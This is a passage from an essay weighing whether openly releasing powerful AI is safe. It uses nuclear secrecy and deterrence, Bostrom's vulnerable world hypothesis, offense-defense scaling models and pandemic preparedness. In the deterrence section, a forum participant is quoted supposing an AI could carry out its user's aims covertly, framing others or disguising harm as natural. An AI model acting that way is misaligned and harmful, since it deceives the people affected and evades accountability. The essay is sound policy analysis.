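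News of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, became public in January 1939 and made the chain reaction much easier to think of. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all did so independently within about a week. Szilard wanted to ask Fermi and Joliot-Curie to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. He eventually persuaded Fermi, with difficulty, to hold back. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and on 22 April published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the German war office began a nuclear project immediately afterward. Grace concluded that the French publication caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programs.

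Szilard had more success in 1940. He stopped Fermi from publishing evidence that graphite would work in a reactor, and another physicist from publishing the idea of a plutonium bomb. Grace thought his efforts had probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

Secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists to the American bomb project. In 1940 they realized that the Americans must be working on a bomb, because the names of leading physicists were disappearing from the journals. But the same scientists took three years to notice an openly published American paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They learned from their spies how important plutonium was.

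Critics of OpenAI can point to Joliot-Curie. Most of the people Szilard approached eventually cooperated, but Joliot-Curie's team defeated his plan for secrecy by insisting on publishing. Alexander feared that OpenAI would do the same in AI research. OpenAI's founders could reply that three other physicists had the idea within days, so secrecy would have delayed it only briefly. They could also cite Niels Bohr, who opposed scientific secrecy because he thought open science was essential to the world's progress.

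I think the episode slightly favors the critics, but only for research that leads to a long and expensive project. Szilard was trying to gain a year or two in a war. Any country that read the French paper still had to find uranium and build an industry, so even imperfect secrecy could be worthwhile. Secrecy about an AI training method gains less time if a rival already has the chips, and it can delay hardly anything once the weights are public.

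### Deterrence and attacks that nobody notices

Alexander thought that nuclear weapons had spread to several countries without disaster. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz had gone further, arguing that their spread could make the world safer because a government won't start a major war if it expects to lose its cities in return. Waltz (1981) observed in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* that only seven countries, counting India and Israel, had acquired the bomb in its first 35 years, and he expected the pace to stay slow. Pakistan and North Korea have acquired it since. Altman similarly hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check, and Waltz's argument is probably the best anyone has made for that kind of balance.

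Waltz attached conditions to his argument. Some of a country's weapons must be able to survive a surprise attack, so that it can retaliate. The country must not need to fire quickly in response to what may be a false alarm. And its weapons must not go off by accident or be fired without authorization.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, doubted that new nuclear states would meet such conditions. In their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz argued that "more may be better" and Sagan that "more will be worse." Sagan's reason was that the organizations in charge of the weapons have biases and make mistakes, so each new nuclear state adds to the risk of an accident or miscalculation. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate a completely unfair fight, since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Eighty years without a nuclear war between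 states favor Waltz so far, but they are weak evidence about something that might happen once in two centuries.

Even if Waltz is right about states, his argument doesn't apply to millions of individuals. An enemy can threaten a state's territory, its cities and its government's hold on power, but an individual may have nothing that retaliation could reach, or may expect to die in the attack anyway. Even if the fear of punishment deterred 99.999% of a million people, ten would be undeterred. Waltz also favored the spread of nuclear weapons only if it was slow, so that governments had time to adjust to each new nuclear state, whereas releasing a powerful AI gives it to everyone on the same day.

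Deterrence also requires victims to know whom to punish. In a forum discussion after OpenAI's launch, one participant said that the world had many nuclear powers and one agency to watch them, and that this somehow worked. Another strongly disagreed, pointing to the hydrogen bombs ready to kill hundreds of millions of people. He thought AI would be harder still, because every nuclear power knows that using the bomb will bring a severe response, but nobody knows whether using AI will.

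A third participant observed that the victims of an atomic bomb might not learn who dropped it, but they would know that somebody had. An AI could look for ways to get what its user wanted without arousing suspicion. It might make somebody else look guilty, or make the result look natural, so that the victims would take it for bad luck and not retaliate.

This real difference supports the misuse version of the objection. An engineered epidemic could at first look like a natural one, and intruders can stay in a computer network for months before anyone finds them. But terrorists often want people to know what they did, and a disaster large enough to threaten a country would attract many investigators, who would have AI too. The participant's more exotic cases, in which humans can't understand the AI's methods, require a superintelligence that obeys its user, and Alexander thought we would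 be lucky to get one.

The accident version doesn't depend on any of this, because a builder who believes his machine is safe has no reason to fear retaliation for what it does. The closest nuclear precedent is the worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which Ord also discusses. Before the first test, Manhattan Project physicists calculated how fast the burning air would lose heat and concluded that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. AI developers have no such calculation for a superintelligence. They can test weaker systems, but the results may not apply to stronger ones.

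### Nonproliferation or resilience

People who feared an American nuclear monopoly in the 1940s proposed international control, not giving everyone the bomb. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have put the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work under an international organization. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz treats this episode mainly as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. It also shows that fear of a single owner doesn't by itself lead to openness. OpenAI's founders could have aimed for shared control without wide distribution, though the precedent suggests it would have been hard to achieve.

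Governments settled for nonproliferation, letting a few states keep the bomb and trying to stop others from getting it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang applied this approach to AI. They wanted governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking them and denying them to terrorists and other rogue actors. They also wanted developers to protect the weights of dangerous models, since nobody can reverse a release.

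"Superintelligence Strategy" proposed a form of deterrence between rival states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to dominate the rest by building a superintelligence, the others could sabotage the project, for instance by attacking its data centers. Each country would know this and hold back. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, but this threat is supposed to stop a country from building a superintelligence at all.

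The proposal sensibly deals with states and individuals separately, given the limits of Waltz's argument, but both halves depend on chips being scarce. Rivals can threaten a data center because it is large and hard to hide, but that threat no longer works once the model has been published and copied thousands of times. Keeping chips from terrorists won't help much either if a company with plenty of chips publishes a model that terrorists can run on a few rented ones. The strategy therefore works against misuse only if developers also withhold the weights of models that could do serious harm, which is roughly what critics asked of OpenAI in 2015.

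The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they accept that AI will have large effects, but they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being weapons. In May 2026 they returned to the nuclear comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, because the core techniques are well known and the public gets access to models at most a few months behind the best. A government serious about stopping the spread would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control where researchers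 travel.

They also consider nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single barrier. One discovery that makes training much cheaper could break that barrier, and a society that had depended on it would be unprepared. They would rather work on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks from any source.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about feasibility is strong, and Kimi K3 supports it, but it doesn't answer the objection to openness. The Model T bomb has no bottleneck either, and Alexander concluded from this that nobody should publish the instructions. If AI is as hard to contain as they think, a dangerous release is harder to correct and no less dangerous. They need a separate argument that society can cope with the harm. They offer resilience as the answer to misuse, but for the accident version of the objection they rely on doubts about superintelligence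 and on the view that AI will spread slowly through the economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both.

Critics of the comparison have a stronger argument about what the public loses under restrictions. Keeping bombs from the public deprives it of almost nothing, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that helps with medicine, education and ordinary office work. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software much like a weapon, limiting exports and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. Nuclear technology also produces electricity, but a country can share reactors and still keep bomb designs secret. AI developers often can't separate the useful part from the harmful part so neatly.

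Alexander's closing inference is too quick, because two technologies can be equally dangerous and still call for different policies if one does far more good. This weakens the misuse version of the objection where the likely harm is limited, such as a rise in fraud, since the benefits of openness could easily be larger. It makes little difference to an argument about human extinction, except that larger benefits make a mistake about the probability more harmful.

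The comparison is least fair to the founders on defense. A household with a nuclear bomb can't use it to stop a neighbor's bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union built interceptor missiles with nuclear warheads, but neither could have protected its people against a large attack, so both relied on the threat of retaliation. An AI that finds a weakness in a program can help the program's owner repair it, and an AI that helps design a virus might also help design a vaccine. When critics joked about giving everyone a bomb because most people are good, they chose a technology that good people can't use to defend themselves. Whether defenders with the same AI could stop an attacker depends on the particular attack, and the nuclear comparison can't settle it.

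## The assumption that defense keeps pace with attack

When Levy asked about Dr. Evil, Altman answered that most people are good and that their many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor. That answer works only if four things are true:

1. Most of the people who have the AI are good.
2. Their AIs are about as capable as the attacker's.
3. They find out about the attack and act in time.
4. They can still stop the harm once it has begun.

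Altman argued that most people are good, and he hoped to give everyone the same AI so that no one had a more powerful one. He assumed that good people would act in time and that their actions would help.

Having a majority of good people does not guarantee that defense will keep pace with attack. Suppose that all but one of a town's 10,000 residents are kind. If the exception breaks windows, the others can catch him and replace the glass. If he poisons the reservoir one night, most of them may drink from it before anybody falls ill. The proportion of good people is the same in both cases. Good people have mostly managed to contain bad ones in the past, but that was partly because a bad person could seldom hurt more than a few people before somebody stopped him. The founders were proposing to give everyone a technology that might change this.

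The forum commenter objected that "not every attack necessarily has a defense." Another participant imagined Dr. Evil turning the planet into grey goo, a hypothetical mass of tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they touch, and joked that by Altman's reasoning, somebody else should apparently then build a machine to turn it into "a nicer color of goo." Nobody has built grey goo, and perhaps nobody can, so the joke isn't evidence about real dangers. But its logic is fair, because a million well-meaning people with the same technology would not be able to restore the planet.

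Giving everyone the same AI doesn't make them equally strong. Bostrom pointed out that if developers all share the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. This probably helps the founders' case, because banks, governments and software companies own far more computers than most criminals do. But timing helps the attacker, who can prepare for months before the defenders know about the threat.

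### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom challenged the founders' assumption in his 2016 paper on openness. He imagined that as biotechnology matures, it becomes cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protecting against its release and spread remains "prohibitively costly." In a world with many independent centers of power, he would expect a release eventually. A terrorist could release the organism, but it could also escape from a laboratory by accident, or somebody could use it in a war or to back up a blackmail threat. The chance of avoiding a release shrinks as more independent actors have the technology.

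He then asked whether attackers might have the same advantage in cyberwarfare, advanced drones or molecular nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules), or in some technology that only a superintelligent AI would invent. He didn't claim that they had it in any of these, but he argued that a world which cannot coordinate is "hostage to the possibility," because it has no way to cope if even one such technology turns up. He wanted some arrangement for robust global coordination, and he thought this might be easier to reach if fewer actors had advanced AI.

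In his January 2017 slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom called this possibility the "vulnerable world hypothesis." The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, any small group of reasonably competent people with access to it could take an action that would destroy the world, "independently of what other people did after the action was taken." If that is true of a technology, good people who also have it cannot stop the harm once it has begun, however many of them there are.

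The wording rules out a useful response after the attack, but people might still prepare before it, for example by vaccinating everyone or by removing the weakness that the attacker needs. In the best version of Altman's answer, then, the good majority would have to use its AIs to make the world harder to attack before anyone attacks it.

In the same slides, Bostrom guessed that the leading developer's head start might be a couple of years if developers share little, a few months if they share a lot, and zero if they share everything. He then listed three suppositions, joined by "or," and wrote "doom" after them, so any one of them would be enough. The first two are that safety takes significant extra work after the AI is finished and that a safe AI is at first less capable. These repeat his worry about close races and belong to the accident version of the objection. The third, that the vulnerable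 world hypothesis is true once advanced AI exists, is mostly a worry about misuse.

Yet he recommended "openness for now." He wanted the leading groups to become able to pause sharing later, until it was safe to resume, and to commit credibly to sharing the benefits. Someone in 2017 could therefore accept the whole objection and still be happy for OpenAI to publish its current research.

Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, broadened the idea from the destruction of the world to the devastation of civilization, which he defines as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis is that some set of capabilities will make this extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present the police can't reliably stop individuals from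 doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and governments can't reliably solve global problems together. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

The part of the paper most useful to the dispute over OpenAI compares two weapons. If five semi-skilled people working for a year could build one small nuclear bomb, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could, in the same time, make a germ that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. The germ would be no easier to make than the bomb, but one success would be enough. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

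### What the offense-defense balance measures

Political scientists developed the idea of an offense-defense balance to explain wars over territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, trace it to a 1978 article by Robert Jervis, who described the relative ease of attack and defense both by how much an investment in attack achieves against an investment in defense and by how much a country gains by striking first. Later writers have mostly used "offense-defense balance" for the comparison of investments and treated the gain from striking first separately.

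In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones defined the offense-defense balance as a ratio. If a state must spend $3 million on its forces to defeat one that has spent $1 million, he said, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe noticed that this definition assumes the ratio stays the same as both sides spend more, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million, when the ratio might well change. The definition also treats an attack as either a success or a failure, though many attacks partly succeed.

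They therefore start with a function F(A, D), which gives the success that an attacker who invests A can expect against a defender who invests D. For a chosen level of success S*, the balance is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect that much success:

$$R_{S^*}(D)=\frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D)=S^*\}}$$

If a city spends $100 million protecting its water supply, and somebody can still expect to poison a thousand people for $1 million, then R is 100. A higher R means an easier attack. R applies only to one kind of harm at one level of spending, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI in general favors attackers.

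Altman's answer can hold even when defense costs more than attack. Protecting airliners from bombs costs vastly more than making a bomb, but governments can afford it because they are vastly richer than terrorists. The good majority has most of the world's money, so it can bear the higher cost of defense for a long time. His answer fails when defense costs so much more than attack that even the majority's resources aren't enough, or when nobody knows of a defense to spend them on.

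Knowing whether attack or defense is easier without AI doesn't settle the matter either. In another online argument about openness, one participant said defense is fundamentally harder because a defender must watch every direction and an attacker needs only one. Another replied that attackers have their own troubles, such as long supply lines and the risk that neutral countries will join the other side. A third view was that none of this matters much, and that people should ask which side AI helps more. An AI that is good at spotting the early signs of an attack might help defenders a lot even if their job remains harder.

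The founders' plan would have given defenders advanced AI too. The misuse version of the objection therefore succeeds only if a harm is offense-dominant at every level of access, meaning that it stays far easier to cause than to prevent even when all the defenders have the same AI as the attacker.

### Two claims that support opposite policies

Someone who says that a harm favors the attacker regardless of how widely AI is spread could mean either of two things.

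The speaker may mean that giving AI to defenders doesn't close the gap. Suppose an AI can guide a biology student through work that used to require a government laboratory, but can't help anyone produce and distribute a treatment before most people have caught the disease. Each new user then adds a possible attacker and does little for the defense, which is a reason to restrict the AI.

Or the speaker may mean that the attacker doesn't need AI at all, perhaps because the instructions are in every university library and the ingredients are easy to buy. The AI would then give hardly any uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with existing tools. Keeping the AI closed would prevent almost no attacks and might deprive defenders of something useful. In that case, governments should control the ingredients or stockpile medicine instead, and they would have no security reason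 to oppose open AI.

The objection to open-sourcing AI holds only if attackers keep their advantage over defenders when both have AI, and if AI makes a real difference to what attackers can do. Showing that a terrible harm is already cheap to cause and within everyone's reach gives no reason to withhold AI.

How much an AI adds to an attacker's abilities also depends on who the attacker is. A government with its own weapons program may gain nothing from a model that would let a lone graduate student do what only governments could do before. Evidence that the most capable attackers don't need AI is therefore weak evidence that giving it to everyone is safe.

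### A million holders

An example with invented numbers makes it easier to see how much Altman's answer demands of defense. Suppose a million people have a powerful AI, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it to attempt a catastrophe. These are very good people by any ordinary standard. If a fraction d of attempts fail because somebody stops them, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year among N people, each with a chance p of making an attempt, is:

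$$1-(1-p(1-d))^N$$

| People with the AI | Share of attempts that defenders stop | Yearly risk of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | none | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| 10 | none | 0.001% |

Without any defense, the risk of a catastrophe in the first year is 63%. If defenders stop 99% of attempts, the yearly risk falls to about 1%, but over a century that adds up to 63% again. If only ten people had the AI, the risk would be about 0.001% a year even with no defense. To reduce the risk from a million people to that level, defenders would have to stop 99.999% of attempts.

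The founders could fairly object that this fixes the quality of the defense in advance, when their idea was that defense would improve as more people had AI. Even if defense does improve, the risk, while small, is roughly N × p × (1 − d), so ten times as many holders means ten times as many attempts. Spreading the AI that widely therefore lowers the risk only if it cuts the share of attempts that get through by more than a factor of ten.

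Suppose that a thousand people have the AI at first and that defenders stop 90% of attempts. The yearly risk is about 0.01%. Then the developer releases it to a million people, and with so many of them working on defense, defenders stop 99%. The share of attempts that get through falls to a tenth of what it was, but there are a thousand times as many attempts, so the risk rises a hundredfold to 1%. The release would leave the risk unchanged if defenders stopped 99.99% of attempts, and would cut it to a tenth of its original level if they stopped 99.999%.

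Such large improvements are possible. A general remedy can defeat almost every attack of a given kind at once, and a million users might find one that a thousand had missed. But people can often benefit from a defense without having the AI that produced it, as they would from a vaccine that a model helped to design. If ten careful companies could supply the same defenses to everybody, openness would add attackers without adding protection. Openness adds protection only through defenses that people could not otherwise have had, such as a repair that the owner of an obscure system has to make himself.

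The formula assumes that the holders act independently. Real attackers copy each other, and Bostrom notes that an act of mass destruction becomes more tempting once somebody has done it. If attempts cluster but their average number stays the same, more years will pass without one, but the bad years will be worse because several attacks at once may overwhelm a defense that could handle one. If copying also increases the total number of attempts, the danger is greater still.

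It also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of getting past the defense. A defense that stops 99% of attempts might instead stop 99 out of 100 methods every time and never stop the remaining one. An attacker who finds that method can repeat it or post it online, and the 99% figure is then a poor guide to how many attacks the defense will stop.

### What happens as both sides get better

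Releasing a powerful AI increases the capabilities of attackers and defenders at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe's main finding is that these increases often don't cancel out, and that which side gains the advantage depends on how far the increase has gone.

Their simplest example is a border wall. A country that can afford to wall only half its border gains little, because the enemy can go around the end. Twice the money would close the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. They suggest that something similar happened to France in 1940. France had fortified part of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but had not extended it along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German plan exploited the gap. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might well have done better.

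They found the same pattern in a model of software flaws. A program has N flaws that nobody knows about. The attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D are each measured by the number of flaws that it uncovers, and the two sides search at random. The defender repairs whatever he finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that he alone has found. The expected number is:

$$E[S]=\min(N,A)\cdot\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

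When an attacker and a defender are equally good at finding a program's flaws, improving both equally can help the attacker at first and the defender later. If the program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 flaws that the defender hasn't repaired. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. Beyond that the number falls, and it reaches zero when each side finds all ten, because the defender has repaired them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

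Defense can overtake attack as investment grows when an attack has many possible entry points and a fully defended point holds. At low levels of investment the attacker finds gaps, but at high levels the defender covers every point. In some conflicts, though, the defender can't cover every point at any level of spending.

Missile defense is probably one of these. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, every interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. An attack with ten missiles lands one hit on average, and an attack with a thousand lands a hundred. Both sides have multiplied their efforts by a hundred, but the ship is much worse off. It can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way.

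Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a scenario in which an attacker sends millions of cheap exploding drones against an aircraft carrier and its escorts, and the defenders respond with their own swarm. Unlike interceptor missiles, defensive drones could hover in place, coordinate closely and take on several attackers one after another, so a large enough swarm might block every path to the ships. As both swarms grow, the attacker would gain at first, but the defender might gain later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the defender's later gain plausible but far from certain.

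Actual drones haven't clearly favored attack or defense. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* disputes the view that they have shifted the balance toward attack, because they are vulnerable from the air and the ground and require costly equipment and trained operators. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, argue that drones could help Taiwan resist China by increasing an invader's losses and complicating its supply. Taiwan would have to buy them cheaply, keep producing them and overcome China's countermeasures. Both works are about armies and offer little evidence about what a lone attacker could do to a crowd. But a drone attack on a crowd, however horrible, doesn't spread after it is over, so drones are a poor candidate for the technology in Bostrom's hypothesis.

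The theory of scaling gives the founders a reason they lacked in 2015 to expect that defense could win in the end, even if it is losing now. But it also supports their critics, because a world in which everyone's AI keeps improving may have to pass through the middle of the curve, where attackers do best, before it reaches the safe end. That may be acceptable if the attacks during that period are thefts and power cuts, but not if one of them could kill a large part of humanity. A developer who accepted the theory might reasonably give defenders the AI first and everyone else later.

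The model also makes defense look easier than it is, because it treats defenders as a single body that repairs a flaw everywhere as soon as anyone finds it, and it assumes that no new flaws appear in the meantime. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, and it isn't obvious what covering every point would mean there, short of protecting nearly every person.

The theory also applies only when AI gives people more of what they already have. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) distinguish such changes from the arrival of new kinds of weapon, whose effects are much harder to predict. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had made defense far easier, and the years of trench warfare surprised governments. A superintelligence would presumably invent new ways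 to attack and to defend, and nobody can say in advance which would be better. Neither the founders nor the critics had evidence about whether defense would keep up in that case.

### When publishing helps the defenders

OpenAI started a public argument about this in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that writes text. It at first withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Some researchers objected that secrecy was bad for security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that anyone with bad intentions could do the same.

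Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observed that the critics had borrowed this reasoning from computer security. People who discover a software flaw usually tell the developer first and the public later. This works well because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely, and installs automatically on millions of computers. Attackers might also have found the flaw on their own, so they learn less from publication than it seems.

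Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Publishing the design of a new virus doesn't help doctors much if nobody can make a vaccine against it, and there was still no vaccine for HIV after decades of trying. The blueprint of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbors protect themselves from one.

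Before publishing a piece of research, Shevlane and Dafoe would therefore ask whether attackers or defenders would have got the knowledge anyway, whether attackers can use it, and whether an effective defense exists that people can put in place cheaply. Publication helps attackers most if they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone," skilled enough to apply the research but not to have done it themselves. The scientific idea in a release may matter most to a rival laboratory, while the trained weights matter most to people who can't afford to train a model.

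They concluded, tentatively, that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their reason was that AI tends to exploit human habits, which nobody can update over the internet. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognize each other by voice, a habit nobody would want to give up. The argument is persuasive for fraud and propaganda, but less so for an AI that finds flaws in programs, because the attacker is then exploiting ordinary software and the old case for disclosure may still apply.

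Laboratories often say that holding back research is pointless because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this excuse aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a field that can agree on rules, since otherwise every laboratory can use the others as its excuse to publish. It is harder to follow for a laboratory that can't influence its rivals. If the knowledge will be public next month anyway, holding it back protects people for a month.

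Their framework covers only security, and they say that the other benefits of open science could outweigh a loss of security. It also deals mainly with deliberate misuse, though they suggest in an appendix that much of it would also apply to careless users.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, extended this kind of analysis from research papers to whole AI systems. They treat society as the defender and list six things that can tilt a system toward harm or protection:

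- what the system is able to do
- who has access to it
- how easily people can modify it
- how it spreads
- what safeguards it has
- the social and political conditions around it

The same system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another. A model that predicts protein shapes, for instance, can help people find new treatments and also design harmful biological agents.

They expect attackers to have a natural advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less planning and cooperation than protecting everything. They also weaken the founders' second premise, that the defenders' AIs will match the attacker's, by pointing out that people with poor internet access or little technical skill can't do much to defend themselves with an AI, even a free one. An attacker is by definition competent with the AI, while his victims may never have used it. But the list is unweighted, so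 a developer can use it to decide what to examine before a release, but would need evidence about particular harms to judge whether, say, the gain from letting defenders modify a model exceeds the loss from letting attackers do so.

### A single owner and no counterweight

The numerical example left out the danger that worried the founders most, which was that the only owner of a superhuman AI could hope to rule the world and might be tempted to try. It gave each of the ten holders the same one-in-a-million chance of doing something terrible as an ordinary member of the public, who couldn't hope to rule the world with an AI that everyone else had too.

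Suppose instead that a single owner has a 2% chance per year (also an invented number) of using the AI to seize permanent power, and that nobody could resist. That owner would be twice as dangerous as the million holders when defenders stop 99% of attacks. Altman was right to fear this, and restricting access to a single company doesn't reduce that risk.

This is the founders' best reply, and it works if three conditions hold. First, the main danger must be domination, which takes time and which rivals of similar strength can resist while it is happening. Second, the AI's owner must be fairly likely to attempt it. Third, defenders must mostly be able to prevent or survive the attacks that ordinary holders could make. If widely shared AI leads to a lot of fraud and some serious hacking, but not to plagues, many people would sensibly choose that over a permanent dictatorship.

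The reply fails if a small group could cause a catastrophe on its own and nobody could stop it in time. A rival AI may prevent a company from taking over the government, because the company needs the government to keep giving way. But a rival AI can't undo the release of a germ or deter a person who doesn't mind dying.

Altman also relied on other AIs to contain one that went wrong by itself. Bostrom doubted this because, if everybody runs copies or slight variations of the same published system, the AIs that should restrain a faulty one may all have the same fault. Openness makes this more likely, because laboratories will reuse each other's code instead of writing their own. He added that even a lasting balance among AIs might not be good for people, just as competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once lived alongside them.

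He considered a more hopeful picture, in which AIs with different goals compete to offer people good terms, as companies compete for customers. But companies compete under laws that a state enforces. He thought that without a state strong enough to regulate the AIs, people might end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, looking for safety by siding with whichever great power seemed likely to win.

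The reply also supports less openness than the founders wanted. Restraining one powerful owner requires only a few others of comparable strength, and perhaps a government able to inspect them all. In his 2017 slides, Bostrom suggested that trusted leading groups might coordinate or pool their research and promise to share the benefits and influence. These groups could collude or break their promise, but having five owners instead of one would provide most of the restraint that universal access would, with far fewer possible attackers.

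## Engineered pathogens

Bostrom used a cheaply engineered microorganism as an example of a harm that good people could not undo. Unlike a bomb, which does its damage once and in one place, a contagious pathogen copies itself inside the people it infects, and they spread it to others without meaning to. Whoever releases it has to succeed only once and may never go near most of the victims. The defenders have to notice the outbreak, identify its cause and get protection to people all over the world.

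They also have very little time. If infections double every five days, one infection becomes about a million after 100 days, or 20 doublings. Another 50 days would bring the total to about a billion, though in practice growth would slow as the pathogen ran out of people to infect.

Vaccines against covid-19 took much longer than that. In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. Western regulators first authorized a covid vaccine in December, when the disease had killed about 1.5 million people, and many people in poor countries waited at least another year for a dose. Testing, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all of that time.

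In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that this asymmetry could threaten civilization. He points out that covid-19, a relatively mild pandemic, killed more people than any nuclear weapon has. He thinks powerful states have little use for a pandemic weapon, because it spreads slowly and they can't aim it. He worries more about "zealots" who want mass death and whom nobody can deter. He roughly estimates that more than a thousand people fit that description, though most lack the necessary skills. He considers a catastrophe neither inevitable nor especially likely, but he says the same of a large nuclear war, which governments work hard to prevent.

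### The gain-of-function dispute

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, biologists had been arguing for four years about whether some knowledge was too dangerous to publish. News broke in 2011 that two laboratories, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had made a bird flu virus more contagious among mammals. People call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen a new ability. The US government's biosecurity advisers asked the journals to leave out the details, then changed their minds, and both papers appeared in 2012.

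Supporters of the research said it would help health officials recognize dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics thought safer experiments could provide most of these benefits. They feared accidents at least as much as deliberate copying of the work. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a colleague estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, put the risk more than a million times lower.

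In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function experiments on influenza and two other viruses. The pause lasted until December 2017, so it was in force throughout the argument over OpenAI. In May 2016 the government's advisers concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight.

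Biologists were already disagreeing about the question OpenAI's critics raised, whether publication helps the people who protect the public more than it helps the careless and the malicious. Hardly anyone in the biologists' dispute mentioned AI, which in 2015 could not have helped anybody in a virology laboratory. When a forum commenter joked about giving everyone equal access to bioweapons, the danger he had in mind came from skilled people and published papers, and he could only guess that AI would one day add to it.

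Esvelt (2021) told a congressional committee that he knew of no one with access to a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands of people would probably have access to one in the near future. A year later he estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates could already assemble a virus from a published genome, and lacked only the knowledge of which virus would start a new pandemic. He wanted researchers to stop looking for such viruses and to stop publishing what they found.

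### What defenders can prepare

Esvelt proposes that governments delay the spread of the knowledge and materials, detect any outbreak early, and protect people well enough that the pathogen dies out.

Protection doesn't have to reach everyone. Let R be the number of people that each infected person would infect if nobody took precautions, and let e be the share of those infections that precautions prevent. The outbreak shrinks if each case leads to fewer than one new case:

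$$R(1-e)<1,\quad\text{or}\quad e>1-\frac{1}{R}$$

If R is 3, precautions have to prevent just over two thirds of infections. If R is 10, they have to prevent more than 90%. So the defender can leave many gaps and still stop the outbreak, whereas in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model he has to cover every point. He would still be too late to save the first victims.

Esvelt emphasizes defenses that work against any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. He wants comfortable, reliable respirators for all essential workers, so that people still get food, water and electricity. He also wants overhead lamps in buildings that emit a germicidal light which appears to be harmless to people. By his account, these lamps can remove more than 90% of the pathogens in the air and on surfaces within seconds. They would not stop people from infecting each other in homes and cars without lamps,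 but a government could install them years before an attack.

For early detection, he proposes reading all the genetic material in routine samples and looking for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, because a test for a known disease would miss a new one.

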